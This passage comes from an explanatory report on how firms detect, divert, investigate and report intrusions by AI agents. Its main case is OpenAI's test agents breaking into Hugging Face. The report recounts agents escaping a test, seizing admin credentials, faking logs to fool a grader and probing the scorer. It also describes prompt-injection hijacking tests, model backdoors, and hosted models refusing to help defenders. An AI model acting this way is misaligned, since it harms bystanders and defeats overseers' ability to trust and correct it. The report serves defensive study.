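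The researchers then told agents running on six models to give a false name. The agents did so in 92 per cent of runs, and the combined method's accuracy fell from 95 to 8 per cent. The text still identified the right model in 77 per cent of runs. When the researchers ignored any name for which they had no writing samples and used the text instead, accuracy recovered to 79 per cent.

This correction makes the method worse at recognising new models. When the researchers put a few decoys on the internet, one identified an attacker running DeepSeek V4.1 in DeepSeek's own harness, neither of which was in their study. The corrected method would have named the wrong model, because the text comparison can only match an attack to a model already in its collection. The correction also doesn't protect against an attacker giving the false name of a model in the collection, a case the researchers did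 not test. Adding a model takes only a few recorded attacks, but someone has to do it each time a developer releases a new one.

Harnesses are identifiable because their programmers made different choices. Some harnesses hide part of a password before the model sees it. They also differ in how long they wait for a slow reply and whether they send several requests at once. One decoy delayed a reply by 150 seconds and recorded what the harness did in the meantime. Rules based on such details identified the right harness among four candidates (Hermes Agent, OpenClaw, OpenCode and Claude Code) in 92 per cent of runs.

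These percentages may not hold in real attacks. The researchers ran every attack themselves and used all 15 models about equally often. Real attackers seem to prefer DeepSeek's cheap models, so a result that names a rarely used model is more doubtful. The study also covers few of the strongest closed models, because most refused the attack tasks. An earlier method called Trace identified the model's family from typed commands in 98 per cent of sessions, but it chose among only seven models in one scenario.

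Correctly identifying the model also doesn't reveal who is operating it, since thousands of people can run the same model in the same harness. If the model is available only from its developer, the firm knows which company might have records of the attack. If anyone can download the model, the firm learns roughly how capable the attacker is but has no company to ask for records.

### Moving the attacker to a copy

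A firm that detects an attacker at its web shop can block the requests, but an AI agent will often try something else. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) tested a way of letting the attack continue against a copy of the shop.

Before any attack, a language model reads the application's source code, predicts where an attacker might strike, and plans fake pages and credentials. An ordinary program then watches each visitor. If a visitor opens a fake page, uses a fake credential or attacks one of the predicted weak points, the program sends all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application. The copy has its own fake secrets and is vulnerable to the same exploits as the real application.

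The researchers tested this on web applications with known flaws, attacking each application once with the defence and once without. One attacker was Claude Opus 4.8, and the other was DeepSeek V4 Flash running in ARTEX, the harness behind several of the large campaigns of late 2026.

| Attacker | Applications | Broken into without the defence | Broken into with the defence | Exploit worked only on the copy |
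|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40, used to design the defence | 26 | 5 | Not recorded |
| ARTEX | The same 40 | 20 | 0 | 14 |
| ARTEX | 20 new ones | 15 | 0 | 12 |

The last row is the best evidence because the researchers had not used those applications to design the defence. In the middle row, only 31 of the 40 defended runs were valid. Across both sets, 30 of the applications that ARTEX broke into without the defence also had a valid defended run, and ARTEX failed on all 30 with the defence. If its true success rate against the defence were 11.6 per cent, it would have a 2.5 per cent chance of failing 30 times in a row, since (1 − 0.116)³⁰ ≈ 0.025, so the experiment can't rule out that roughly one attack in nine would succeed.

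The defence usually recognised ARTEX within five or six requests, which took 20 to 27 seconds. The application was exposed until then, and detection partly depended on the agent probing widely enough to hit a lure. The model that planned the defence had correctly predicted the vulnerable part of the code in only 22 of 39 applications. A more careful agent that went straight to the flaw might have succeeded before the defence reacted.

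ARTEX also reported planted secrets to its operator as genuine in 30 of 120 tasks, including 20 in which it had not broken into anything. Claude Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs. The two attackers had different harnesses and instructions, so the difference may not be due to Claude being the stronger model.

Two other systems try to keep agents busy with decoys but leave a path to the real target open. AgentSnare adds fake files and services during the attack, based on what the agent has done so far. Its developers reported no break-ins on 15 applications, even when the agent had three attempts at each. AgentTrap places fake services beside the real one and keeps its responses consistent with its earlier ones. It reduced the share of successful attacks from 95.8 to 79.2 per cent, so a firm under repeated attack would probably still be breached.

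Roh and colleagues did not compare their defence with blocking every visitor they recognised as an attacker, which might have protected the real applications equally well. Diversion gives the defender a record of the exploit and gives the attacker false results, but it requires a second copy of the application. Each visitor in the experiment had a separate connection, so the program never had to work out which requests belonged together. An attacker who kept changing addresses could look like a new visitor each time.

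If the pump maker's shop mistook a customer for an attacker, the customer would stay on the copy and could place an order that the firm never received. A program that imitated ordinary browsing was never diverted to the copy in 117 runs, but it didn't log in, search or upload files.

### What ARTEX agents revealed to Amazon

Amazon's recordings come from real attackers. Moses says that between 3 October and 5 November 2026, MadPot captured requests from ARTEX agents that included the agents' operating memory. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports that the decoys imitated popular services for accessing language models.

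A harness normally sends a model its instructions and a record of its earlier work with each request, because the model does not remember previous requests. The agents apparently mistook the decoys for working model services and sent them this information. The recordings therefore covered attacks on other organisations, which an ordinary honeypot would not have recorded.

In the largest campaign, agents stole keys to AI models. They looked for AI applications exposed to the internet, took the keys stored in them, checked that the keys worked and added them to a shared pool. They then used the stolen keys to run the models that searched for more. The records listed hundreds of targets, including installations of LiteLLM and One API, programs that hold keys to several model providers. Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms*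 lists default administrator passwords, unfinished installations and exposed settings files among the weaknesses the agents used.

The instructions also showed that the operators had decided in advance which countries the agents should work through and in what order. The agents were to prefer companies' live systems to personal projects and grade each stolen credential by what it could reach. Sample instructions put targets in mainland China and government websites off limits and required all outgoing traffic to pass through intermediary servers. Another campaign used live deepfakes (AI-generated video of a person) to try to pass cryptocurrency exchanges' identity checks.

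Amazon notified customers who might have been affected, but it could not verify every result in the records. A firm listed as a target was not necessarily breached. Although Amazon had the agents' instructions, it had only moderate confidence that the operators were several separate groups linked to China. Its evidence included prompts in simplified Chinese, Chinese time-zone settings and the choice of targets.

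Other MadPot data suggest that attackers have become much more interested in AI software. Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026) reports that attempts to exploit known flaws in AI software rose from about 680,000 in the first quarter of 2026 to 6.2 million in the third. That is an increase of roughly 800 per cent, compared with about 80 per cent for other technologies. The median time before a new decoy received its first attack on AI software fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026, and the fastest attack came after 87 seconds. A firm that waits a day to add a password to a new AI server may therefore be attacked before it does so.

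But a network like MadPot gives an incomplete picture of attackers. Decoys on the public internet mostly attract attackers who search widely, while a spy who has already chosen a firm has no reason to visit one. Some agents can also recognise decoys and avoid them. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend that organisations with existing honeypots start collecting data on agents and that governments fund research into decoys designed for agents.

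### Why firms should not strike back

The decoys described so far act only on the firm's own systems, but researchers have also built some that turn the attack against the attacker's machine. One of these, Mantis, has an active mode that uses prompt injection to make an attacking agent compromise the computer it runs on. Another, BlackSea, stocks a honeypot with files altered to run the defender's code once the attacker takes them. Pasquini and colleagues, some of whom developed these systems, warn that such methods can count as hacking back and are therefore not generally usable.

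Being attacked doesn't give a firm legal permission to enter someone else's computer. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorised access and has no general exception for victims who retaliate. Many other countries have similar laws, and the attacker's computer may be in one of them. It is less clear how these laws apply to text on a firm's own server that misleads an attacking agent. But if the firm wrote the text to make the agent run commands on the attacker's computer, the firm would find it hard to argue that the resulting access was accidental.

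Striking back can also hurt someone who did nothing wrong. Attackers often work through machines they have broken into, so the attacking computer may belong to a hospital or a small shop. After OpenAI's agent escaped from its test, it worked from someone else's server. The intruder may also be a tester whom another department hired. Damaging the machine could also destroy evidence.

A milder idea is to waste the attacker's money by keeping an agent busy with endless fake material. Bridges and colleagues see potential in this because the attacker pays for model use at every step. In the campaign that Amazon recorded, however, the agents ran on stolen keys, so the bill would have gone to earlier victims. Briefly delaying an agent while staff respond is easier to justify than trying to run up the bill.

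### What a small firm can set up

The pump maker could begin with decoy credentials, which require little more than a few hours of staff time. It could create an administrator account that nobody uses, remove all its permissions and leave its password in a file on the print server. It could also put a cloud key with no permissions in an old settings file, and a fake price list among the pump designs. Each decoy needs an alert that reaches a person at any hour.

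A second decoy can considerably raise the chance of detection. Suppose an agent finds 20 passwords on the print server and tries ten of them at random. If one of the 20 is a decoy, the agent has a 50 per cent chance of triggering the alarm. If two are decoys, its chance of missing both is 10/20 × 9/19, or about 24 per cent, so the chance of detection rises to 76 per cent. An agent that tries every password it finds will always trigger the alarm. Detection is less likely if the decoys look out of place, so the firm should name them like its real accounts.

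A firm could use free honeypot software to turn an old computer into a decoy server. A simple imitation of a file server is enough to record who connects. The firm should exclude its own security scanner from the decoy's alerts and make sure the decoy can't reach real machines.

Decoy credentials cause so few false alarms that a firm can let software automatically disconnect any machine from which someone tries the fake password. If losing the machine would stop production, the software should call a person instead. Otherwise, an intruder who recognised the decoy could use it to make the firm shut down its own factory.

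Diverting attackers to a copy of the web shop is less suitable for a firm of this size. Planning the decoys cost Roh and colleagues only about $2.00 to $2.40 per application, but the pump maker would also have to run and update the second shop and rescue any customers sent there by mistake. Identifying the attacker's model is also better left to researchers and large security companies, because it requires an up-to-date collection of recorded attacks. The pump maker would do better to try its own fake password every few months and check that someone responds to the alarm.

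## Investigating an intrusion, tracing its source and warning others

After an alarm, a firm's staff have to trace how far the intruder got and remove it, usually before they know who is behind the attack. They also have to decide whom to warn. The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face is the best case for studying this work, because both Hugging Face and OpenAI, whose agents were responsible, published long accounts of it.

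### What happened at Hugging Face

Hugging Face uses isolated programs called workers to process the datasets that its users upload. On Saturday 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset that made a worker return files from its own disk. The files contained credentials for Hugging Face's live systems. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's technical report, the company had restricted which internet addresses a dataset could refer to but not which local files. Later that day, an agent used a second flaw in dataset processing to run its own commands. OpenAI's agents eventually ran commands on 41 workers, according to the company's technical report of August 2026.

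The agents used one worker to take full control of the machine it ran on, and collected more credentials. Hugging Face organises its machines in clusters, and one connecting program that could reach many of them had an account with full administrator rights because of a set-up error. The agents obtained that account's credential at 22:43 UTC on 11 July. According to noze, this made them administrators of several clusters at once. OpenAI says the agents went from the first worker to controlling machines in several clusters in less than 13 hours.

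The agents had also found a key to the private network that links the company's devices, and on 12 July they used it to reach 181 devices. They downloaded four private code repositories. On 13 July they proposed a change to one of them that made Hugging Face's automatic build system contact an outside address, but nobody merged the change.

| Date in July | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
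| 9 | 3,779 | Setting up a base outside Hugging Face |
| 10 | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 | 7,677 | Entry and movement between clusters |
| 12 | 3,892 | Private network and source code |
| 13 | 1,130 | Data theft, attempts to keep access, clean-up |

Published accounts of the Hugging Face intrusion give different dates because they start from different events. Hugging Face's reconstruction runs from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, about four and a half days. The agents spent the first two days preparing, and OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's live systems to 11–13 July. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* also puts the time inside the company at about two and a half days. Willison's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) dates the start of the attack to "Thursday 8th", but that Thursday was the 9th. The well-known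 total of about 17,600 actions covers the whole campaign, including roughly 4,900 before 11 July.

The damage to customers was small. Hugging Face found that the agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with hacking tests, and some records of search queries. It found no changes to the models or software it publishes.

Hugging Face and OpenAI differ on whether private code was changed. According to noze, Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised changes or branches (separate working copies of the code). OpenAI says its agents modified a private repository, on a branch that no longer existed afterwards. Both statements can be true if the review looked only at what remained. Investigators should therefore check records of deleted branches and accounts as well as current ones.

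### Detecting and removing the agents

Hugging Face used a language model to sort its security alerts and, in its first disclosure, credited the links between those alerts with exposing the intrusion. Its later report was more critical. Several security tools had raised alerts, noze recounts, but they got too low a priority, and nobody connected them while the attack was running. The AI-assisted triage therefore detected the intrusion late. The agents were running commands on Saturday, and their last recorded action came on Monday, after the security team had cut off their network access. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend contributed to the delay.

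According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the agents were hard to remove because they switched routes and rebuilt their access whenever defenders closed one path. Hugging Face fixed the flaws in its dataset processing, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the credentials it knew the agents had touched. It then began replacing other credentials as a precaution.

The agents had stolen a key for signing login tokens as well as passwords, so replacing the passwords would not have been enough. Anyone with the key can make new tokens, so cancelling the stolen ones achieves little until the firm replaces the key. On 12 July, an agent used a forged token to download a private 731-megabyte file.

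The firm also has to find copies of secrets that the intruder has left behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found signing-key material that earlier agents had stored on OpenAI's own network, and used it to regain administrator access.

It is unclear how much of the decline in activity was due to Hugging Face's defences. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that many of the agents stopped early on 12 July, a day before the last recorded action, for unknown reasons. A criminal running such agents would probably have restarted them.

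### Reconstructing 17,600 actions

Hugging Face combined its own logs with logs it retrieved from the machine the agents had used as a base. That machine belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, who had left a program on it open to the internet without a login. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, notes that Hugging Face later corrected its report to clarify that Modal itself had not been breached.

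These outside logs were valuable because they recorded the agents' commands, while a victim's own logs mostly record the effects. A firm that finds such a machine should ask its owner or the hosting company to preserve and share the logs. Accessing the machine without permission could break the same laws as hacking back.

The agents had encrypted and compressed stolen data, split it into pieces and moved it through public websites, including Hugging Face's dataset pages. Investigators found only 25 per cent of the stolen secrets with a simple search of the logs. They found the rest after working out the encryption. If they had stopped at the simple search, Hugging Face might have left those remaining secrets in use.

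The company then had AI agents read the whole record, build a timeline and list the affected credentials. The agents sorted the actions into about 6,280 related groups. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

Most of the attackers' actions had failed, so the number of actions is a poor measure of the damage. Hugging Face's Adrien Carreira also told Forlini that the agents had made every destructive request to the company's cloud services in a test mode, which simulates an action without carrying it out. An investigator who searched only for deletion commands could have wrongly concluded that the agents had destroyed a great deal.

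An intruder's own logs can also be false. The agents had studied how to fake their records because they thought a grader would read them. METR found that the agents had successfully falsified records in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined, though always on a small scale. Hugging Face compared the agents' logs with its own, which is good practice for any firm that recovers files from a machine the intruder controlled. The security company HiddenLayer provided another check by analysing the tools and stolen data that the agents had left in public repositories.

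Even with OpenAI's full cooperation, METR could not read all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files it had, and it relied heavily on AI agents that it said were often unreliable. It used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI. An ordinary firm couldn't afford this and would do better to focus on finding out which credentials and data the intruder reached.

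OpenAI also set limits on METR's review. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked for a review of 7 to 13 July only. METR gives the formal start as 26 June, but almost all the transcripts it read were from 7 July or later. OpenAI could remove confidential material, although METR says any important removals are noted in the text. The review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation, so METR's findings do not confirm OpenAI's account of when it noticed the attack.

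### When hosted models refuse to help the victim

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable models. This required sending them many real attack commands and a large amount of exploit code, and the models refused much of the work. Hugging Face concluded that the providers' safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". It switched to GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own machines. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the attack data inside the company.

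The models mostly judge each request on its own and usually can't check who sent it, which is why they refused to help victims and why they sometimes help attackers.

Hugging Face advises firms to prepare before an incident by choosing and testing a capable model that they can run themselves. Testing it on harmless examples is not enough, because SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* warns defenders not to assume that their tools will work on real attackers' files. A firm could keep the logs from an authorised attack test and check whether the model will read them and get the facts right. The model should not be able to change anything on the network, because the logs may contain prompt injection.

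The pump maker is unlikely to buy servers for an emergency that may never happen. It can ask the incident response company it would call whether that company has such a model, what it has tested the model on, and where the pump maker's data would go.

The case quickly became a political argument. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, wrote that the guardrails "actually impaired defensive security" and that American models should not refuse tasks that Chinese models perform. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said defenders can't have tools that refuse to examine hostile code or get their accounts flagged during an attack. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, quotes both men and notes that Delangue's business depends on open models.

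The main objection is that looser safeguards would also help attackers. GTG-1002's operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms, and they could as easily have claimed to be investigating an attack. Hugging Face accepted part of this objection, writing in its disclosure that the experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

The objection is weaker for tasks such as sorting logs and listing stolen credentials, which help a victim far more than an attacker, so providers could relax their filters there at little risk. Explaining how an exploit works is more dangerous because an attacker with a broken exploit could use the explanation to fix it.

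### Verified access for defenders

Some providers try to solve this problem by checking the customer as well as the request. A security team proves who it is and what work it does, and the provider then relaxes some restrictions on the team's account but continues to monitor it. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that it had brought Hugging Face into its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, and encouraged other defenders to apply. By then, Hugging Face had already done much of its forensic work with GLM-5.2.

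Anthropic's verification programme serves a similar purpose. Access to the strongest models is narrower, as with Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol Daybreak.

| Option for an investigation | Main advantage | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hosted model | Strong and available immediately | May refuse the work or flag the account |
| Hosted model with verified access | Strong, with fewer refusals | Needs approval in advance; attack data goes to the provider |
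| Open-weight model on the firm's own machines | No provider can block it; data stays inside | Needs hardware and skilled staff; may be less capable |

Verified access helps a firm only if it applies before it needs the access. The checks could favour large companies with known security teams over a small manufacturer with two IT staff. Approved accounts are also valuable to attackers, who already steal ordinary keys to AI models. A provider that relaxes its filters for a customer therefore has to watch more closely for signs that someone else is using the account.

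The Hugging Face case adds an unusual reason to have a model that no provider controls. If Hugging Face had sent its logs to OpenAI's models, it would have given the evidence to the company responsible for the attack before either firm knew who was responsible. A firm that might be investigating an AI developer should be able to do so without that developer's help.

### Why it took until 20 July to find the source

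When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it did not know which model had attacked it or who was running the model. According to OpenAI's report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its own data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on an OpenAI conference talk, lists this contact under 16 July.

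On 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity on the company's network. Staff traced it to agents taking a hacking test, but had no reason yet to connect it with Hugging Face. They then found Hugging Face credentials in an account the agents had used to keep files on another company's storage service.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July so that it could cancel the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of an intrusion into its own systems. It had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence. The companies then realised that they were investigating the same attack, which had ended a week earlier.

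Each company had held only part of the evidence. The server name suggested a link to OpenAI but didn't prove that OpenAI's agents were responsible. An outsider could have broken into that server and used it as a base, as the agents had done to Modal's customer. The matching credentials and the shared storage account made the evidence of the agents' involvement much stronger.

OpenAI had earlier chances to notice the problem. On 27 June, an alert led staff to agents scanning its research network during the same hacking test, and the on-call staff advised that the test need not stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to an internal service. OpenAI made some fixes and resumed the tests two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs. *MultiState Letter to OpenAI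 re Hugging Face* (2026) demanded OpenAI's records of any earlier unauthorised access by its models.

OpenAI's agents had also used Hugging Face accounts before the July attack, through leaked access tokens. On 13 May, one agent searched Hugging Face for a missing file, and on 26 May others created a repository and a small relay program. OpenAI has found no link between these events and the July attack. Still, a firm that has just discovered an intrusion should search its logs from the several months before the first known break-in, because the same operator's agents may have got in earlier.

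### Model, harness, operator and state

Finding the source of an attack involves several questions, and a firm can answer one of them without being able to answer the others.

| What to identify | What Hugging Face said on 16 July | What later emerged | What the answer is useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Unknown | GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal OpenAI research model | Deciding which provider may have records |
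| Harness | Apparently built for security research | OpenAI's set-up for a hacking test | Predicting how the agent will behave |
| Operator | Unknown | OpenAI | Demanding that someone stop the attack; legal claims |
| Responsible state | No accusation | No sign that a state directed the attack | Sanctions and diplomacy |

Hugging Face was roughly right about the harness, but this did not lead it to the operator, because a security-research harness could have belonged to a criminal, a spy or a legitimate tester. The company described one agent system, while METR later counted about 700 agents in the attack. Many agents that share a base and the same stolen credentials can look like a single intruder to the victim.

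Motive was also hard to infer. Hugging Face concluded from the agents' actions and the data they took that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their test. METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that they mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Both explanations involve cheating, but Hugging Face could not have distinguished them using only its own logs.

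It would have been easy to blame a foreign government, because the attackers' behaviour would also fit a well-funded spying operation. They were fast and persistent, used previously unknown flaws, hid their traffic among public services and took source code. On 20 July, Delangue was still talking about "initiating humans" who he believed had not yet become involved.

Schneier on Security remarks that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. If Hugging Face had blamed China on 16 July, it would have accused a country that had nothing to do with the attack, and investigators might have paid less attention to evidence pointing to an American laboratory. A false accusation is also hard to withdraw once politicians have repeated it. Hugging Face instead published what it knew about the intrusion and said it did not know which model was responsible.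 This is the best course for most firms, because they rarely need to know which country is responsible in order to contain an attack.

Identifying the operator does not show whether it meant to attack. Schneier asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and compares the case to the Morris worm of 1988, an experiment that spread out of control. The act's main offences require someone to have acted knowingly or intentionally, and OpenAI says the agents' actions were unintended. A victim may still have a civil claim. To support it, the victim needs to preserve its logs in their original form and record who has handled them.

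### Who noticed first in other cases

Hugging Face found the intrusion itself, which seems to be unusual when a laboratory's agents are responsible. In the same incident, the agents used leaked credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. OpenAI discovered this during its own review and said it would notify the services' owners.

In September, Fortune (2026) reported that outside researchers had also traced OpenAI's agents to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, where the agents had made almost 30 edits between May and July to leave each other links. On text-sharing sites, agents had exchanged more than 100 messages while working on a task about cancer statistics in Iowa. They had also requested a single news page at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times, which put their database queries and someone's access key into a public log.

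Some of this activity was closer to misuse of a public website than to a break-in, so the site owners may have had no alarm for it. Vanderbilt's case still shows that counting requests per page can help detect such misuse, because tens of thousands of requests for one old page are easy to notice even if each request is harmless.

Anthropic has reported similar cases in which its agents escaped from their test environments to cheat on tasks. METR's Frontier Risk Report documents dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. In the cases that CERT-In reported in October, the affected Indian organisations learned of the access only when the developers told them.

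These cases don't show how often victims notice intrusions, because firms may keep quiet about those they find themselves and nobody can count those that remain undiscovered. They do show a gap in reporting rules that apply only to victims. CERT-In can require reports of incidents such as unauthorised access, as the law firm JSA (2026) explains, but an organisation cannot report an intrusion it has not noticed. For laboratory incidents, requiring the developer to report would work better, because the developer has the agent's logs and can search them for other victims.

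METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, preferably with independent researchers. That would help explain why agents misbehave, but it would not protect the victims unless the companies also told them promptly.

A firm can prepare for a warning from a stranger. The pump maker should publish a security contact on its website and have someone read the messages, including at weekends. Staff should know how to pass on a warning that mentions the firm's name, accounts or addresses, even if it comes from a researcher they have never heard of.

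### What a useful warning contains

The exchange on 20 July worked because OpenAI and Hugging Face gave each other details that each could check in its own records. If the pump maker discovers that an intruder used an engineer's login to reach a customer's plant, its warning to the customer could contain the following.

| Part of the warning | Example | Use to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Time and time zone | 11 July, 18:00 to 23:30 UTC | Limits the logs that staff have to search |
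| Affected access | Remote maintenance account PM-47 | Staff can disable it immediately |
| Confirmed actions | Two logins and a list of connected machines | Indicates how far the intruder got |
| Attempts that failed | A request to change pump settings | Suggests what the intruder wanted |
| Traces to look for | A new account created minutes after a login | Works even if the intruder changes address |
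| Unknowns | The operator, and whether the intruder copied files | Prevents false reassurance |
| Action and urgency | Disable the account now and check the control computer today | Staff know what to do first |
| Contact | The number in the maintenance contract | The customer can check that the warning is real |

Many warnings consist mainly of internet addresses, which can help, but an agent can change them quickly. The agents at Hugging Face used more than 100 single-use addresses on one public web service, so a list of used addresses would have stopped little. Blocking the whole service might have interrupted legitimate work. Warnings are usually more useful when they describe credentials, targeted software and sequences of actions, because the intruder cannot change these as easily.

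If the sender names a model or an operator in the warning, they should state how confident they are and why. They should never include working passwords or keys, because anyone who intercepts the warning could use them. They should instead identify a stolen key by its owner and its last few characters.

The sender also needs a channel that the intruder can't read. The OpenAI agents had taken credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging service, so they could have read any discussion of the response there and learned which accounts the company was about to close. A firm should keep a list of phone numbers outside its network for this purpose.

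Early warnings are worth sending even when they are incomplete. Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens and check their recent activity before it knew who had attacked it. The pump maker could tell its customer to disable the account within the first hour and send the details later. If the intruder used a previously unknown flaw, the firm should also tell the software's maker privately, because a public description would help other attackers until a fix is available.

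### A new alert standard and exchange

IAPS has proposed a standard for alerts about malicious agents and an exchange for sharing them between organisations. Similar arrangements already exist for other attacks. National response teams such as CERT-In and agencies such as CISA collect reports and publish warnings. In many industries, companies share information through their sector's information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC). Security teams also have a common format for describing threats (STIX) and a protocol for exchanging those descriptions (TAXII).

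A standard for agents could still add useful information to alerts, such as the suspected model and harness, the level of confidence, any agent identifier and the provider that could cut off access. Recovered instructions could reveal the next targets, as they did when ARTEX agents sent their working memory to Amazon's decoys. The simplest approach would be to add these fields to STIX, which allows extensions. A separate standard would force firms to convert alerts between systems, and STIX can already describe the ordinary stolen passwords and exploits that an agent intrusion also involves.

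The argument for a new exchange is that existing groups may leave out the organisations with the best evidence. AI providers can see an attacker's requests, and cloud companies can see the servers an attacker rents, but they may not belong to the same sector group as a targeted manufacturer or hospital. Such an exchange could have shortened the week when Hugging Face and OpenAI each held half the evidence. Inviting providers into the existing groups could achieve much the same without asking small firms to join and monitor another organisation.

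The value of either arrangement would depend on how fast it delivered warnings. The PaperCut agents had broken into 78 organisations an hour after the mass attack began, and into at least 395 by the end of the campaign. A warning at the one-hour point could have protected about 317 organisations, or 80 per cent of the victims, if it had reached all of them and each had disconnected its server. By midnight, the agents had compromised about half of the installations they would eventually reach. A weekly bulletin, or a committee that approves each alert, would have been too slow to help against this campaign.

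Fast alerts work only if software can act on them without waiting for a person, but an attacker who joined the exchange or stole a member's account could then send a false alert that made hundreds of firms block a supplier. The exchange would therefore have to sign its alerts and record who sent each one. Members could let software automatically take actions that are easy to reverse, such as limiting connections to one vulnerable program, and have a person approve the rest.

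Members would also have to be willing to report. Companies may stay silent because they fear lawsuits, bad publicity or revealing customers' data, and a better format would not remove those fears. Legal protection for good-faith reports and the option to hide the victim's name would probably help more. An exchange that collected only the intrusions companies were happy to publicise would miss many of the attacks other firms most need to hear about.

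## Risks of running another developer's model inside the firm

Firms also install foreign and rival models themselves. The pump maker may want one to write code, answer customers' emails or investigate an intrusion, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2. The firm gives this model access that an attacker's agent would have to break in to get.

### Five risks, and where the model runs

Some of the risks depend on whether the firm uses the developer's service or runs an open-weight model itself.

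| Risk | On the developer's service | On the firm's own machines |
|---|---|---|
| Data reaches the developer | Yes, with every request | Only if the software around the model connects to the developer |
| Malicious code in the download or its software | Small, because the firm installs little | Yes |
| Behaviour planted in training | Yes | Yes |
| Insecure or politically biased output | Yes | Yes |
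| Takeover by instructions hidden in documents | Yes, though the provider may filter some | Yes, and the firm has to supply any filters |

Running the model locally keeps data away from the developer but adds the risk of malicious code. The last three risks remain because they come from the model's parameters.

Requests to a hosted model can contain contracts, source code or passwords. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, consultant Daniel Card tells firms to ask whether they are sending confidential data to a third party. The question applies to domestic providers too, especially those that compete with the firm. If a firm rents an open-weight model from a cloud company, that company receives the data instead of the developer.

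A model's parameters are only numbers and can't open a network connection by themselves. But some older file formats can also carry code that runs when someone loads the model, and many models come with extra scripts. Newer formats such as safetensors store only the numbers, which removes the danger from the model file, but the scripts can still contain hostile code.

A firm can verify a download by comparing its checksum, a short code calculated from the file, with the one the developer published. This shows whether someone changed the file after the developer published it, but not what the developer put in it. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) warns that small changes to a finished model's parameters can add hidden behaviour that conventional checks of a file's origin don't cover.

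### How easily hidden instructions take over an agent

Prompt injection can happen even when the model's developer means no harm. A stranger could send the pump maker an email that looks like an ordinary enquiry but hides an instruction to forward the customer list, and the agent that reads it might follow the instruction. CAISI calls this agent hijacking.

In its September 2025 tests, CAISI found that agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time, were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. The ratio alone doesn't show the absolute risk, since it could mean 12 per cent against 1 per cent or 60 per cent against 5 per cent. CAISI hosted the model itself, so a firm that runs it locally gets the same weakness.

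GLM-5.2 did much better in July 2026. CAISI gave agents a simulated office and hid instructions in emails, calendar events and documents, with four goals for the attacker. For each combination, it picked the most effective of 31 published attacks in one set of scenarios and then used that attack in another set. None of the selected attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

CAISI then used software that kept generating new attacks against each model. GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones. The test covered only one attack goal and one place to hide the attack. Only the American models ran with filters, supplied by their providers, which may explain part of the gap. The comparison is still the right one for a firm that would run GLM-5.2 without adding filters.

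Other evaluations of Chinese models don't help a buyer judge how easily a model can be hijacked. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking on hacking, programming, science and mathematics, and UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 only on hacking and safeguards. CAISI also estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, but a less capable model isn't necessarily easier to hijack.

Changing supplier won't remove the risk of an agent being hijacked. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 frontier models. They succeeded at least once against every model. The number of successes differed sharply between models, and the more capable models were not always safer. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on the less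 robust ones too, but the reverse was rare.

None of these results shows that a developer made its model vulnerable on purpose. A developer that wanted to spy on its customers would gain little from a weakness that any stranger can exploit. Too little training against injected instructions would explain the failures, but CAISI measured only how often they happened and didn't test what caused them.

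### Less secure code after political words

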